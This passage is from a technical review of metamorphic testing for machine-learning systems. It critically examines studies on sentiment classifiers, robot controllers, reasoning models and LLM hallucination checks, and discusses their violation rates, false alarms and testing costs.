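| MetaQA | 69.9% | 50.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 62.5% | 30.6% |

MetaQA also did better on average with the other three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but it still missed about half of GPT-4o's wrong answers. One likely reason is that a model that consistently treats a false answer as true will accept rewordings of it and reject contradictions of it, just as it would for a true answer. All four models are now old, so newer ones may give different results.

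About 30% of the answers that MetaQA flagged were correct. This can happen when the model answers a question well but writes the altered sentences badly or misjudges them. In the brain example, one sentence meant to contradict the original answer said that 90% of the brain is typically unused, which agrees with it. Yang and colleagues found that using more altered sentences improved the results, with diminishing gains, and they recommend ten. The process used about 16 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) as answering the question alone.

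Some later tools check answers against a source other than the model's own memory. According to Zheng and colleagues, MetaRAG splits an answer into individual facts, replaces words with synonyms or antonyms, and checks the new sentences against documents that the system retrieved for the question. If the documents included the fact that people use nearly all of their brains, the claim that they use only 10% would fail, however consistently the model repeated it. But an answer that repeats an error in the documents would pass.

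## What happens when both kinds of test are run on the same system?

Three studies from 2026 combined stability checks with output-aware checks on the same models. The first tested a sentiment classifier, which passed nearly all the stability tests but failed most of the negation tests. The second tested robot controllers, and checking whether a robot completed its task often gave a different result from checking the path of its arm. The third tested language models on science problems, but its results are harder to interpret because its score cannot show whether a changed answer is right. None of the studies had people judge which reported failures were real faults.

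### A sentiment classifier that often ignores "not"

Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, on about 200 short reviews. The model labels each text positive or negative and gives a confidence score. Three simple rules swapped in synonyms from a fixed list, added spelling mistakes or changed the word order, none of which should change the label. A fourth rule inserted "not", which should reverse the label. The failure counts in the table are calculated as if there were exactly 200 texts.

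| Edit | Expected label | Share as expected | Failures | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Same | 100% | 0 | 0.0011 |
| Spelling mistake | Same | 98.5% | 3 | 0.0045 |
| Word order | Same | 96.5% | 7 | 0.0005 |
| Negation | Opposite | 28.5% | 143 | 0.0145 |

The model failed 10 of the 600 tests in the first three rows and 143 of the 200 negation tests. It behaves rather like the keyword model described earlier, which gave the same label to "good" and "not good". A tester who ran only the first three rows would conclude that the model was very reliable.

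The reliability of the 28.5% figure depends on the rule that inserted "not", and some of the published examples are poor. The rule turned one review into "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", which is ungrammatical and still sounds negative. Karanam and Bhargav illustrate the model's failure with "The movie was not good and entertaining", but a reader may be unsure whether "not" also applies to "entertaining". The paper reports no human check of whether the edited texts had the opposite sentiment.

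The scoring also has a problem. The paper's list of sample violations includes two negated reviews whose label changed from negative to positive. The negation relation requires the label to change, so these should be passes. Either the list contains mistakes or the scoring differed from the paper's description.

If the scoring was as described, the main result can hold even if many of the edits were bad. If the rule reversed the sentiment of only 100 of the 200 texts, the model must still have failed on at least 43 of those 100, because it changed its label on only 57 texts in total. That is far more than the 10 stability failures. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points either way, but checking the edited texts by hand would do more to show how bad the model is.

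The stability failures need checking too, because a perturbation can correct an error in the model's original answer. One review reads "the script kicks in, and mr. hartley's distended pace and foot-dragging rhythms follow". The model labelled it positive, then negative after the rule swapped the first two words. The review is plainly unfavourable, so the second label looks correct. The same seems true of both published failures from spelling mistakes, in which the model changed its label for an unfavourable review from positive to negative.

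The perfect score for synonyms may also come partly from the method. If a review contains no word on the fixed list, the rule leaves it unchanged, and a deterministic model will always pass.

Karanam and Bhargav recorded confidence as well as labels, which could have made even the stability tests output-aware. But the score measures the model's confidence in whichever label it chose. If an edit changes the prediction for a review from 95% positive to 95% negative, the score stays the same even though the label has changed. This may be why the word-order edits have the smallest average change in confidence despite causing the most label changes among the stability tests. Tracking the probability of one fixed label, such as "positive", would avoid the problem.

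The study covers one small model of an older type, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current language models.

### Two verdicts on the same robot run

In the sentiment study, the stability tests and the negation test used different edits. Valle and colleagues made a closer comparison by applying two checks to the same runs. They tested five vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1), which turn a written instruction and camera images into commands for a robot's motors. The models controlled two simulated robot arms on four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another and putting it into a container.

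The conventional check uses the final state of the simulation. To pass the picking task, for example, the robot must lift the object at least 2 cm and hold it there for five consecutive frames. The metamorphic check compares the path of the robot's hand in the source run, T, with its path in the follow-up run, T′, using the Fréchet distance, d(T, T′). If a person walked along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never turning back, this distance would be the length of the shortest leash that could connect them throughout. Identical paths have a distance of zero even if the hand moves at different speeds, but a single wide swing in one run can make the distance large.

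The researchers defined five relations:

| Edit | Example | Output relation |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Pick the apple" becomes "Grab the apple" | d(T, T′) ≤ δ |
| Extra object | Add a can away from the target | d(T, T′) ≤ δ |
| Brightness | Make the scene slightly lighter or darker | d(T, T′) ≤ δ |
| Negation | "Pick the apple" becomes "Don't pick the apple" | d(T, T′) ≥ δ |
| Moved target | Move the apple by a distance ‖Δp‖ | α‖Δp‖ ≤ d(T, T′) ≤ β‖Δp‖ |

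The first three are stability relations with a tolerance δ. They use ordinary perturbations but are output-aware because they compare the robot's path between runs, which the success check does not examine. A follow-up run can satisfy them and still fail the task. The other two require the path to change. The relation for a moved target requires the change to fall within a band, like the earlier relation for taxi fares. If the robot reaches for the old position, its path changes too little, and if it swings wildly, its path changes too much.

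Valle and colleagues started from 1,864 cases in which the robot had succeeded and applied each edit once to each case, which gave 9,320 follow-ups. They then repeated the comparison with three tolerances.

| Tolerance δ | Failed only the success check | Violated only a relation | Both | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m (strict) | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 7,182 (77%) |
| 0.2 m (medium) | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 4,510 (48%) |
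| 0.3 m (loose) | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 2,300 (25%) |

The paper prints "8882" where the table has 882, but only 882 is consistent with the paper's total of 5,177 for that row. Every row uses the same success check, which the robots failed in 4,295 follow-ups (46%).

### How much of the result comes from the thresholds?

Valle and colleagues conclude that metamorphic testing is effective at finding failures, including many that the success check misses. The counts alone are weak support for this, because the researchers set the three tolerances at about the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile of distances observed in a preliminary analysis. If 20% of the distances are below 0.1 m, the other 80% will violate a rule that allows at most 0.1 m, however good the robots are. Similarly, 50% will violate a rule set at the median, and 20% will violate one set at the 80th percentile.

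The observed rates of 77%, 48% and 25% are close to these. We should not expect an exact match, because the negation relation counts short distances as violations and the relation for moved targets uses a range. But a group of much better robots, with tolerances chosen the same way, would also produce thousands of violations. Valle and colleagues say domain experts helped adjust the thresholds after inspecting the paths. Even so, the counts would be easier to interpret if the tolerance were based on what a task requires, such as the space between the arm and a nearby glass.

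The researchers prefer the medium tolerance, partly because its violations match the failed tasks more closely. According to the table, the robot failed its task in 56% of the follow-ups that violated a relation at this tolerance and in 37% of those that did not. The two verdicts are related, but neither reliably predicts the other. We would expect this if path comparisons measure something different from task success, and also if many violations were harmless.

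Random variation could account for some of both. The study ran each case once, and the researchers acknowledge that the robots do not behave identically every time, so we can't tell whether two runs of the same unedited instruction typically differ by 2 cm or by 20 cm. The study also started only from successful runs. If a robot succeeds at a task 60% of the time, about 40% of its follow-ups will fail even if the edit makes no difference, so we can't attribute all 4,295 failed tasks to the edits.

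With the loose tolerance, adding an object caused the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but this relation also has a questionable premise. Valle and colleagues placed the object about 10 cm from the target and assumed that it would not interfere. That distance may leave little room for a robot hand, so a well-designed controller might use a different approach. The researchers themselves describe violations as "potential faults".

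### Negated orders and the wrong success rule

Valle and colleagues give an example on their project page that further complicates the negation results. They change "Move 7up can near sprite can" to "Would you avoid moving 7up can near sprite can?" and list the follow-up as passing the success check but violating the relation. This suggests that the success check still rewarded the robot for moving the can, although the new instruction was to leave it alone.

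If the study used this rule throughout, it distorts the comparison in both directions. A robot that correctly stays still after "Don't pick the apple" satisfies the negation relation but fails the success check, so it adds to the failures found only by the success check. A robot that picks up the apple anyway passes the success check and violates the relation, so it counts as a failure found only by the relation. That failure is a real fault, but a success check with the right goal would also have found it. A fifth of the follow-ups used negated orders, so the effect on the totals could be large.

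The negation relation is also quite weak. It requires only a different path, so a robot that picks up the forbidden apple from the other side can pass. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, used a stricter test. Their benchmark, NegaBench, uses instructions with an exception, such as placing any food except the chips on the plate. The robot succeeds only if it puts some food on the plate and that food is not the chips, so refusing to move would fail.

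Li and colleagues tested models that they had trained only on positive instructions. π0.5, a later version of π0, had a success rate of 92.77% on positive instructions and 2.60% on negated ones. The rates were 71.09% and 1.05% for GR00T, and 68.20% and 15.40% for π0. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 91.6% of trials with positive instructions and 12.4% with negated ones. These results strongly support the view that current robot controllers handle negation badly. They also show that an ordinary success check can detect the fault, provided someone writes a separate goal for the negated instruction.

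Such a robot may appear stable when a tester only rewords its instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which tested vision-language-action models under seven kinds of perturbation, found them largely insensitive to changes in wording. Further experiments suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. A model that ignores its instructions will follow the same path when "pick" is changed to "grab", which would count as robustness. The problem would show only when "pick" is changed to "don't pick", because the path should then change.

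The opposite mistake is to measure only the response to negation, which can hide a failure on positive instructions. Li and colleagues' method, NegaAlign, adds small trainable layers to a robot model to help it follow negated instructions. With the full method, the model π0.5 succeeded on 88.45% of negated instructions and 92.51% of positive ones. When they replaced the new layers with a simpler version that altered the model's representation of every instruction, negated or not, the model still succeeded on 86.65% of negated instructions but only 40.52% of positive ones.

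### What kinds of robot failure did each check find?

To find out what caused the failures, Valle and colleagues selected 192 of them, half from each check. Two experts watched videos of the source and follow-up runs and explained each failure in their own words. The researchers then sorted the explanations into three broad groups: manipulation, motion, and planning and reasoning. They used three language models to suggest improvements to the categories, but made the final decisions themselves.

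Failures found only by the success check mostly involved planning and reasoning. The robot stopped before finishing the task or acted in the wrong order, for example by failing to lift an object high enough or to let go of it. The relations more often revealed inefficient paths, jerky or unstable movement, and collisions. In some runs the robot made an unnecessary detour because of an irrelevant object, and in others it did not adjust properly when its target moved. A success check usually misses such problems because the object still ends up in the right place.

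This is better evidence for the relations than the number of violations. A collision is undesirable wherever the threshold lies, and the success check was not designed to find one. However, the experts were asked to explain each failure, which presupposes that a failure had occurred. The exercise therefore shows what real faults the relations can find, but not what share of the violations are real. The researchers also selected cases to cover a variety of models, relations and tasks, so the proportions in the sample may not hold for all the violations.

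A tester could also check for collisions directly. A simulator already has the positions of the objects and the arm, so the tester could count contacts without a source run. But comparing paths allows one relation to detect several kinds of bad movement, including some the tester did not anticipate. Someone then has to watch the video to find out what, if anything, went wrong.

### Reasoning models and a changed question

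de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven language models on 19 science and mathematics problems. Each problem had a written reference solution. The researchers used seven versions of each problem that should have the same answer:

- the identical text, to measure random variation
- a paraphrase
- the same facts in a different order
- a longer version with extra explanation
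- a shorter version
- an academic setting, such as an exam question
- a business setting

An eighth, "contrastive" version added a comparison with another scenario or a common misconception. The researchers describe it as a control that changes the meaning, but in their abstract they list it among the edits that preserve meaning.

They converted each model's solution and the reference solution into vectors and measured the similarity between them. For an edit τ to problem p, the change in score is

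Δ = sim(M(τ(p)), s*) − sim(M(p), s*),

where M is the model and s* is the original reference solution. A response counted as stable if the score moved by less than 0.05 in either direction.

| Model | Average score | Average size of change | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
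| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |

de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be less stable than smaller ones of the same family. Their table supports this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller one on both measures. The two Hermes models gave mixed results, since the larger one had more stable responses but a bigger average change. A weaker conclusion, that size alone does not predict stability, fits the results better.

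Text similarity is as doubtful a measure here as it was for "clean" and "not clean", since a solution can get one number wrong and otherwise match the reference. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which could have cut off responses from models that tend to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1. As with the earlier tests, a model that returned the same paragraph for every problem would count as perfectly stable, because its change would always be zero.

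The contrastive version could in principle expose such a model, because its output would not respond to a change in meaning either. The average score on this version fell for all seven models, by between 0.088 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) and 0.449 (gpt-oss-120b). This shows that the outputs did respond to the change in meaning and that the similarity score can detect this.

A model's score can fall after an edit even if the model responded correctly. Suppose a problem asks how far a ball falls in two seconds, and the edit mentions a second ball thrown upwards. If the question is still about the first ball, the answer should not change, and a lower score may mean that the second ball distracted the model. If the new question covers both balls, a good solution will discuss both and so look less like the original reference solution. The study cannot separate these cases because it compared every solution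 with that reference. De Zarzà and colleagues treat the drop in scores as a weakness in all the models, which makes sense only if the correct answer stayed the same.

The control also seems to have affected the main stability rates. All seven percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 152, which is 19 problems times eight versions. If the control was one of the eight, a model that correctly adapted its solution to a changed problem would have lost points for stability. The eight would also include the identical text, which is useful mainly as a baseline. If two runs on the same text differ by 0.05, a similar difference after a paraphrase is weak evidence that the paraphrase had an effect. The baseline is also rather small, at 19 repeated questions per model, because each version ran only once with random sampling.

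Two other studies from 2026 show how to improve such a control. The first, *AgentDiff*, controls for the size of the edits. Adding a contrasting scenario changes far more text than replacing a few words, so a larger reaction may be due only to length. *AgentDiff* compared edits to the words that carry a task's meaning with changes to its presentation, and matched the two groups by the amount of text changed. The edits to meaningful words still altered the agents' answers more often, by 19.69 percentage points, compared with 18.90 before matching, so the size of the edits does not explain the gap.

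A model can change its answer and still be wrong, so *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) used logic problems whose new answers are known. It applied single edits to the same problems, and only some of the edits changed the correct answer. In tasks that ask whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, models did consistently worse when the edit changed the correct answer, and several otherwise strong models declined sharply. The study also checked whether models kept their original answer, which distinguishes a model that did not respond to the edit from one that responded but reasoned badly, as may have happened with Qwen. A test that requires only a different answer would pass the second model.

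### What the three studies leave unmeasured

Together, the studies make a good case for testing stability and responsiveness separately. The sentiment classifier is the clearest example, because its near-perfect consistency would not have revealed its trouble with negation. The robot study also shows that the choice of what to check in the output can change the verdict, even when the edit and the run are the same. The reasoning study is mainly a warning that a meaning-changing test needs its own expected result.

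These studies do not show which approach finds more real faults for the same effort. In the sentiment study, the negation test produced more failures even though the stability tests had three times as many runs. But all 143 failures may come from one weakness, much as one moved review caused 99 violations in the earlier example. In the robot study, both checks used the same follow-up runs, but the success check also needed a goal for each task and access to the objects' positions, while the metamorphic relations needed a source run for every case and a choice of thresholds.

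A fair comparison would give each approach the same budget, including the time to write the tests and review the results. Reviewers would look at a random sample of outputs without knowing which test had flagged them, and decide whether each contained a fault before describing it. The sample would have to include runs that neither test flagged, so that reviewers could find faults both had missed. Reviewers would also group failures with the same cause.

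For robots, the work this requires would be manageable. The two experts in Valle and colleagues' study each needed about an hour and a half to annotate 192 failures. A model could reduce the work further by doing some of the reviewing. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a vision-language model as a test oracle for robots, to judge both whether they complete a task and how well they do it. But researchers would need to check the model's verdicts against human ones before using them to determine which kind of test finds more faults.

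## How often is a reported violation a real fault, and what do the tests cost?

The three comparisons above counted violations, but nobody judged which were real faults. A larger study from 2025, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 36 metamorphic relations on three language models, and the researchers judged a sample of the violations by hand. They classed about 62% as real faults and the rest as false alarms. They also compared the relations with labels, which gives an idea of how many wrong answers pass a metamorphic test.

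### What the published relations require

In *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni searched the literature up to June 2024 and found 44 papers that define metamorphic relations for systems that process language. From these they collected 191 different relations for 24 tasks. The collection is online, and they invite others to add to it. The table groups the relations by what they require of the outputs.

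| Output relation | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 125 | 65% | Add spaces to a question, and the answer should stay the same |
| Difference | 21 | 11% | Remove the keywords from a question, and the answer should change |
| Something else | 45 | 24% | Add an emphasising adverb to a review, and its sentiment should get stronger |

The first row includes six relations that allow one expected difference. For example, a translation should change only where the tester replaced a word. Eight relations in the last row join or remove pieces of text and check that a program still finds the right names. Others require an opposite answer or agreement between several answers.

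These shares are only a rough guide to what researchers test. The list counts replacing any word with a synonym and replacing only nouns as two relations, which inflates the first row. Sentiment analysis has the most relations, 32, but 20 of them come from one paper, while the 24 for translation come from 14 studies. The list also leaves out papers that test only for fairness or bias.

### How often the models violated them

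The researchers used the 36 relations to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all of which are now old. They took 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks: answering questions about a passage, language inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction (stating how two people or things in a text are connected). In total they ran about 561,000 tests, each pairing a source input with its follow-up.

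The average violation rate was 18%, and the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%).

| Output relation | Relations tested | Average violation rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 26 | 15% | 1–37% |
| Difference | 3 | 31% | 27–39% |
| Something else | 7 | 23% | 0–80% |

The difference relations had about twice the violation rate of the equality relations, but there were only three of them: swapping in antonyms, removing keywords and adding a negation. The models may be worse at responding to changes than at ignoring them, as the sentiment classifier was. These edits may also have failed more often, leaving the meaning unchanged, which would produce false alarms. The rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

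The relation with the 80% rate requires the model to give an opposite answer after the input is changed. For example, if a model answers "father" when asked how Charles I is related to Charles II, it should answer "son" when the tester swaps the two names.

For one of the equality relations, the tester gives the model the same unchanged input twice, and the answers failed to match in 10% of tests. Capitalising the question, changing the tense and switching between singular and plural also had 10% violation rates, so there is little evidence that these edits had any effect. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not run every relation on the same mix of tasks, but it suggests that chance could account for much of the 15% average for equality.

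### Comparing the relations with labels

All four datasets have labels, so the researchers could check whether each source answer was correct. The table gives the approximate share of all tests in each category.

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

These shares seem to be averages of the study's separate results by relation, task and model, which would explain why they add up to 101% and why the violations come to 21% instead of 18%.

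A violation is a weak sign that the source answer is wrong. The source answer was wrong in 10 of the 21 tests that violated the relation (48%) and in 27 of the 80 that satisfied it (34%), compared with 37% overall. The link is weak partly because the error may be in the follow-up answer, which the researchers did not check against a label.

The 11% in the lower left is a share of all tests, or roughly 62,000 of the 561,000. The paper's introduction describes these as failures that traditional testing missed, but nobody has confirmed that they are all faults. If 62% of them were real, as in the hand-checked sample, those real faults would make up about 7% of all tests.

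A tester with labels could also have found many of these violations without a metamorphic relation. If an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, the source's label also applies to the follow-up. When the model answers the source correctly and the follow-up differently, the follow-up answer must be wrong, and a conventional robustness test that measured accuracy on the edited inputs would have found it. For equality relations, then, the 11% shows the benefit of running the model on extra inputs, while the relation itself removes the need for labels.

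### Answers that are wrong both times

In 27% of tests, the relation held even though the source answer was wrong. *LLMORPH*, which describes the tool used in the study, gives an example of the reverse, where the source answer was correct but the relation was violated. The researchers gave GPT-4o a passage saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. They asked which geological features glaciers form, and told it to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", but when the tool added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

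Glaciers do carve cirques, so the second answer is true, but the passage does not state this. If GPT-4o had answered "cirque" both times, both answers would have broken the instruction and the test would still have passed. If an equality relation is valid and the source answer is wrong, a follow-up answer that matches it must also be wrong. More paraphrases or spelling mistakes cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

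Two wrong answers can satisfy a difference relation too. If a model is asked for the largest planet in the solar system and then the smallest, and answers "Saturn" and then "Mars", it passes because the answers differ, although the correct ones are Jupiter and Mercury. Even a relation that requires the opposite answer can miss errors when there are only two possible labels. A sentiment model that labels "The room was clean" negative and "The room was not clean" positive passes, although both labels are wrong.

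For the three difference relations in the study, between 14% and 23% of tests passed with a wrong source answer. These figures are approximate because the study's columns are not always consistent. For keyword removal, for example, the violation rate is 39% in one column, but the two label columns for violations add up to 52%.

The 27% probably overstates the problem. For the three metamorphic relations used only for relation extraction, 87% to 89% of source answers were counted as wrong because they didn't match the labels. The models were probably not this inaccurate. A text can support several correct descriptions of how two things are connected, but the researchers compared each answer with only one. They note that both "singer" and "author" would be acceptable for David Bowie and "Space Oddity". So some of the passing answers counted as wrong were actually correct.

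### Judging the violations by hand

To estimate how many violations were real faults, the researchers drew three at random for each combination of model, task and relation. With three models and 108 pairs of task and relation, the sample could contain at most 972 cases. The paper reports 967 cases where it describes the sampling, but 937 in its introduction. Three of the researchers divided the cases among themselves, so each verdict seems to be one person's judgement.

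The margin of error on the 62% is about 3 percentage points. However, the figure doesn't estimate the share of all violations that are real faults, because the sample included the same number of cases from every combination, regardless of how many violations each produced. Suppose one relation produces 900 violations, of which 50% are real, and another produces 100, of which 90% are real. Sampling both equally would suggest that 70% are real, but the true share is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%.

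False alarms made up 0% to 70% of the violations, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of language systems reported rates of 0% to 57%. The researchers conclude that testing language models does not cause substantially more false alarms than testing older language software.

Three relations had many violations and few false alarms. The first requires the output to stay the same after the tool inserts a word. The second requires the answer to reverse when the tool swaps two names. The third requires stronger sentiment when the nouns and adjectives are in capitals, as in "The ROOM was CLEAN". The last two require more than equality, so a stricter relation does not necessarily produce more false alarms. But not everyone would agree that capitals should strengthen a review's sentiment, and someone who disagreed would count many of the third relation's violations as false alarms.

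### What caused the false alarms

Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. An equality relation gives a false alarm when the edit changes too much. One of the study's edits was meant to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" but produced "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which even a person might not understand. A difference relation gives one when the edit changes too little, such as when a tool tries to remove the keywords from "What is the capital city of Chile?" but deletes only "city", so the answer should still be Santiago.

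Comparing free text was another major cause of false alarms. The similarity score described earlier sometimes rated "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning as different. This problem accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In relation extraction, 24% of false alarms occurred because the model gave two different but correct answers, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II. Language inference had no such problems because the model could choose only from three fixed labels, and sentiment analysis had few because the tool compared numbers.

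Changing the similarity thresholds can reduce these false alarms, but the tests then miss some real faults. The researchers chose thresholds that kept 75% of the real faults in their trial data. The violation rate therefore includes false alarms and leaves out some real faults.

Only one violation in the sample came from a relation that made no sense for the input, so the relations were usually reasonable, and most of the problems came from applying them automatically. Simple code made the easier edits, and Hermes 2 made the harder ones, such as paraphrases. Hermes 2 was also one of the models under test, which may have biased its results.

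### Does repeating a test help?

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a violation may be due to chance. The researchers reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times with the same inputs. The table gives the results for all of these tests and for the different kinds of violation in the hand-checked sample, counting the first failure as one of the ten runs.

| Kind of violation | Failed in all ten runs | Failed in six or more |
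|---|---|---|
| All violations | 28% | 62% |
| Real faults | 21% | 54% |
| All false alarms | 23% | 51% |
| False alarms from faulty edits | 46% | 81% |
| False alarms from unrecognised "unknown" answers | 0% | 13% |
| False alarms from several correct relations | 0% | 31% |

Real faults and false alarms recurred almost equally often across repeated runs. Keeping only the violations that occurred in at least six of ten runs would discard about 46% of the real faults and 49% of the false alarms. The share of real faults among the reported violations would rise only from 62% to about 63%.

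The averages combine two kinds of false alarm, and repeating the test helps with only one of them. Repeats don't fix a faulty edit, so a model that cannot understand "apitpul" may fail every time. When the tool misjudges two equivalent answers, the model often words its reply differently on the next run, and the false alarm disappears. Repeats are therefore useful for free-text answers, but testers still need to check the edits.

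The researchers conclude that randomness is not a major concern. This seems too optimistic, since 38% of the violations occurred in half the runs or fewer, and identical inputs produced a violation in 10% of tests. They also repeated only the tests that had failed, so we don't know how many passing tests would have failed on another run. An intermittent violation can still be a real fault, because many users will see a wrong answer that a model gives three times out of ten.

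### Relations derived from formal logic

A tester can avoid many faulty edits by using only changes that provably preserve the correct answer. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles. Each puzzle has premises and a conclusion. The model should answer "true" if the conclusion follows from the premises, "false" if its negation follows and "unknown" otherwise.

An ordinary word swap can change the correct answer. For example, the premise "My car has four wheels" supports the conclusion "I own a car". If the tester replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle might be a quad bike. A model that changes its answer from "true" to "unknown" is right, but an equality test would report a violation.

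Their method applies the edit to a formula instead:

1. Take a puzzle from a benchmark that gives each sentence both in English and as a logical formula.
2. Rewrite a formula using a law of logic. "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird".
3. Have a language model translate the new formula into English, with instructions not to reason about it or simplify it.
4. Give both versions to the model under test and check that its verdict is the same.

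If Γ is the original set of premises, Γ′ the rewritten set and q the conclusion, the laws guarantee that

Γ ⊨ q if and only if Γ′ ⊨ q,

where ⊨ means "logically implies".

Of the 20 relations, ten rewrite individual formulas, two rename the symbols, five change the set of premises and three rewrite the conclusion. Renaming can turn a statement about social media apps into one about objects with property P. The verdict should stay the same if the model reasons from the form of the argument, but it may change if the model relies on information about apps.

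The proof covers only the formulas, so the translation can still introduce a mistake. Some correct translations are also very odd. One rule adds a false alternative to the conclusion, which produces "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one". This is logically equivalent to the original, but a model that gets it wrong might still handle normal English well. The relation that adds an irrelevant premise also needs care, because although an extra premise cannot stop a conclusion from following, it can make an "unknown" conclusion provable, much as a second connecting cable could change the cheapest network in the graph experiment.

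Zhou and colleagues generated 76,298 pairs of puzzles and tested six models on 3,091 of them. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were all more recent than those in the 2025 study. They were often inconsistent, especially when the edit renamed symbols or rewrote the conclusion. Showing them worked examples with step-by-step reasoning helped only partly. Zhou and colleagues also audited a sample of the reported violations and concluded that the rate of false reports was probably low.

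If so, the logical rules may be only part of the reason. The model can give only three verdicts, so the test does not need to compare free text. The language inference task in the 2025 study also had three labels and no comparison errors, even though no such proof supported its edits. Where possible, the researchers also set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word. This should reduce false alarms due to chance, although *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* notes that some models' outputs can still vary at that setting.

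All 20 relations require equality, so a model can still pass by giving consistently wrong answers. Logic can also supply directional relations. If the premises are consistent and the tester negates the conclusion, "true" should become "false", "false" should become "true" and "unknown" should stay the same. A model that always answers "true" would fail this test, but one that always answers "unknown" would pass.

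The method also works only for text that a formula can represent faithfully, such as a logic puzzle or perhaps a simple eligibility rule. Translating a film review into formulas would lose most of what conveys its sentiment.

### Grading the size of a deviation

Some outputs need a tolerance however the input is edited. With the default similarity threshold of 0.8, a pair of answers that scores 0.79 counts as a violation, and so does one that scores 0.05. The four levels of deviation in *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, mentioned near the start, would distinguish these cases.

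The number of violations still depends on the boundary between the second and third levels. Having experts set it, as that study did, is easier to defend than using the robot-arm study's percentiles, but experts can disagree about what counts as moderate.

With grades, a tester can review the largest deviations first, and a developer can see whether a new version has fewer large ones even if the total is unchanged. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* similarly suggests ordering violations by their similarity scores and by the relation that produced them. But a large deviation isn't always a real fault. A badly garbled question can produce a completely different answer, so some of the deviations the tester reviews first may be false alarms.

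### A sample budget

Suppose a company wants to test a question-answering model with 1,000 source inputs, six relations and three repeats. A language model writes the edits for three of the relations, and simple code makes those for the other three. The numbers below are invented, except for the 18% violation rate and the 62% share of real faults, which come from the 2025 study.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
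|---|---|---|
| Runs on source inputs | 1,000 × 3 | 3,000 |
| Runs on follow-up inputs | 1,000 × 6 × 3 | 18,000 |
| Model calls to write edits | 1,000 × 3 | 3,000 |
| Total model calls | 3,000 + 18,000 + 3,000 | 24,000 |
| Pairs to review | 6,000 × 18% | 1,080 |
| Review time at 3 minutes per pair | 1,080 × 3 minutes | 54 hours |
| Real faults | 1,080 × 62% | about 670 |
| Time spent on false alarms | 410 × 3 minutes | about 20 hours |

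The company saves 15,000 calls by reusing the source answers for all six relations. If it ran the source input again for every relation, the total would be 39,000 calls. The estimate of 1,080 pairs assumes that 18% of pairs fail in at least two of the three runs. Reviewers would have more pairs to check if they had to look at every pair that failed even once.

Using the results of metamorphic testing takes human time, so the 2025 study's description of it as finding faults "at zero human cost" is true only of running the tests. At the same three minutes per case, labelling all 1,000 source inputs would take 50 hours, slightly less than the 54 hours for reviewing the violations. With labels, the company could also find consistently wrong answers, and it could reuse the labels for follow-ups whose correct answer stays the same. Real labelling may be much slower or faster, depending on whether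 the questions need an expert. Writing relations, testing the edits and setting thresholds would add to the 54 hours.

Reviewers can save time by judging a random sample of the violations. A sample of 200 pairs takes 10 hours to judge and estimates the share of real faults to within about 7 percentage points. The 670 real faults may also have only a few causes, and a sample of this size would then probably include most of the common ones.

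The company can also skip the review and track the violation rate across model versions, a use the 2025 study recommends. If it keeps the same follow-up inputs, both tests will contain the same faulty edits, so a sharp rise is more likely to come from the model. The rate can still change if the new version words its refusals in a way that the similarity score does not detect.

Suppose instead that a relation passes on all 1,000 inputs. If the true violation rate is p and the inputs are an independent random sample, the chance of seeing no violations in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of approximately

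p ≤ 3/n.

For 1,000 inputs, this is 0.3%. The three repeats and six relations reuse the same 1,000 inputs, so they don't provide 18,000 independent ones. Similarly, a relation like those in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* could form about half a million pairs from these inputs, but the pairs wouldn't be independent either.

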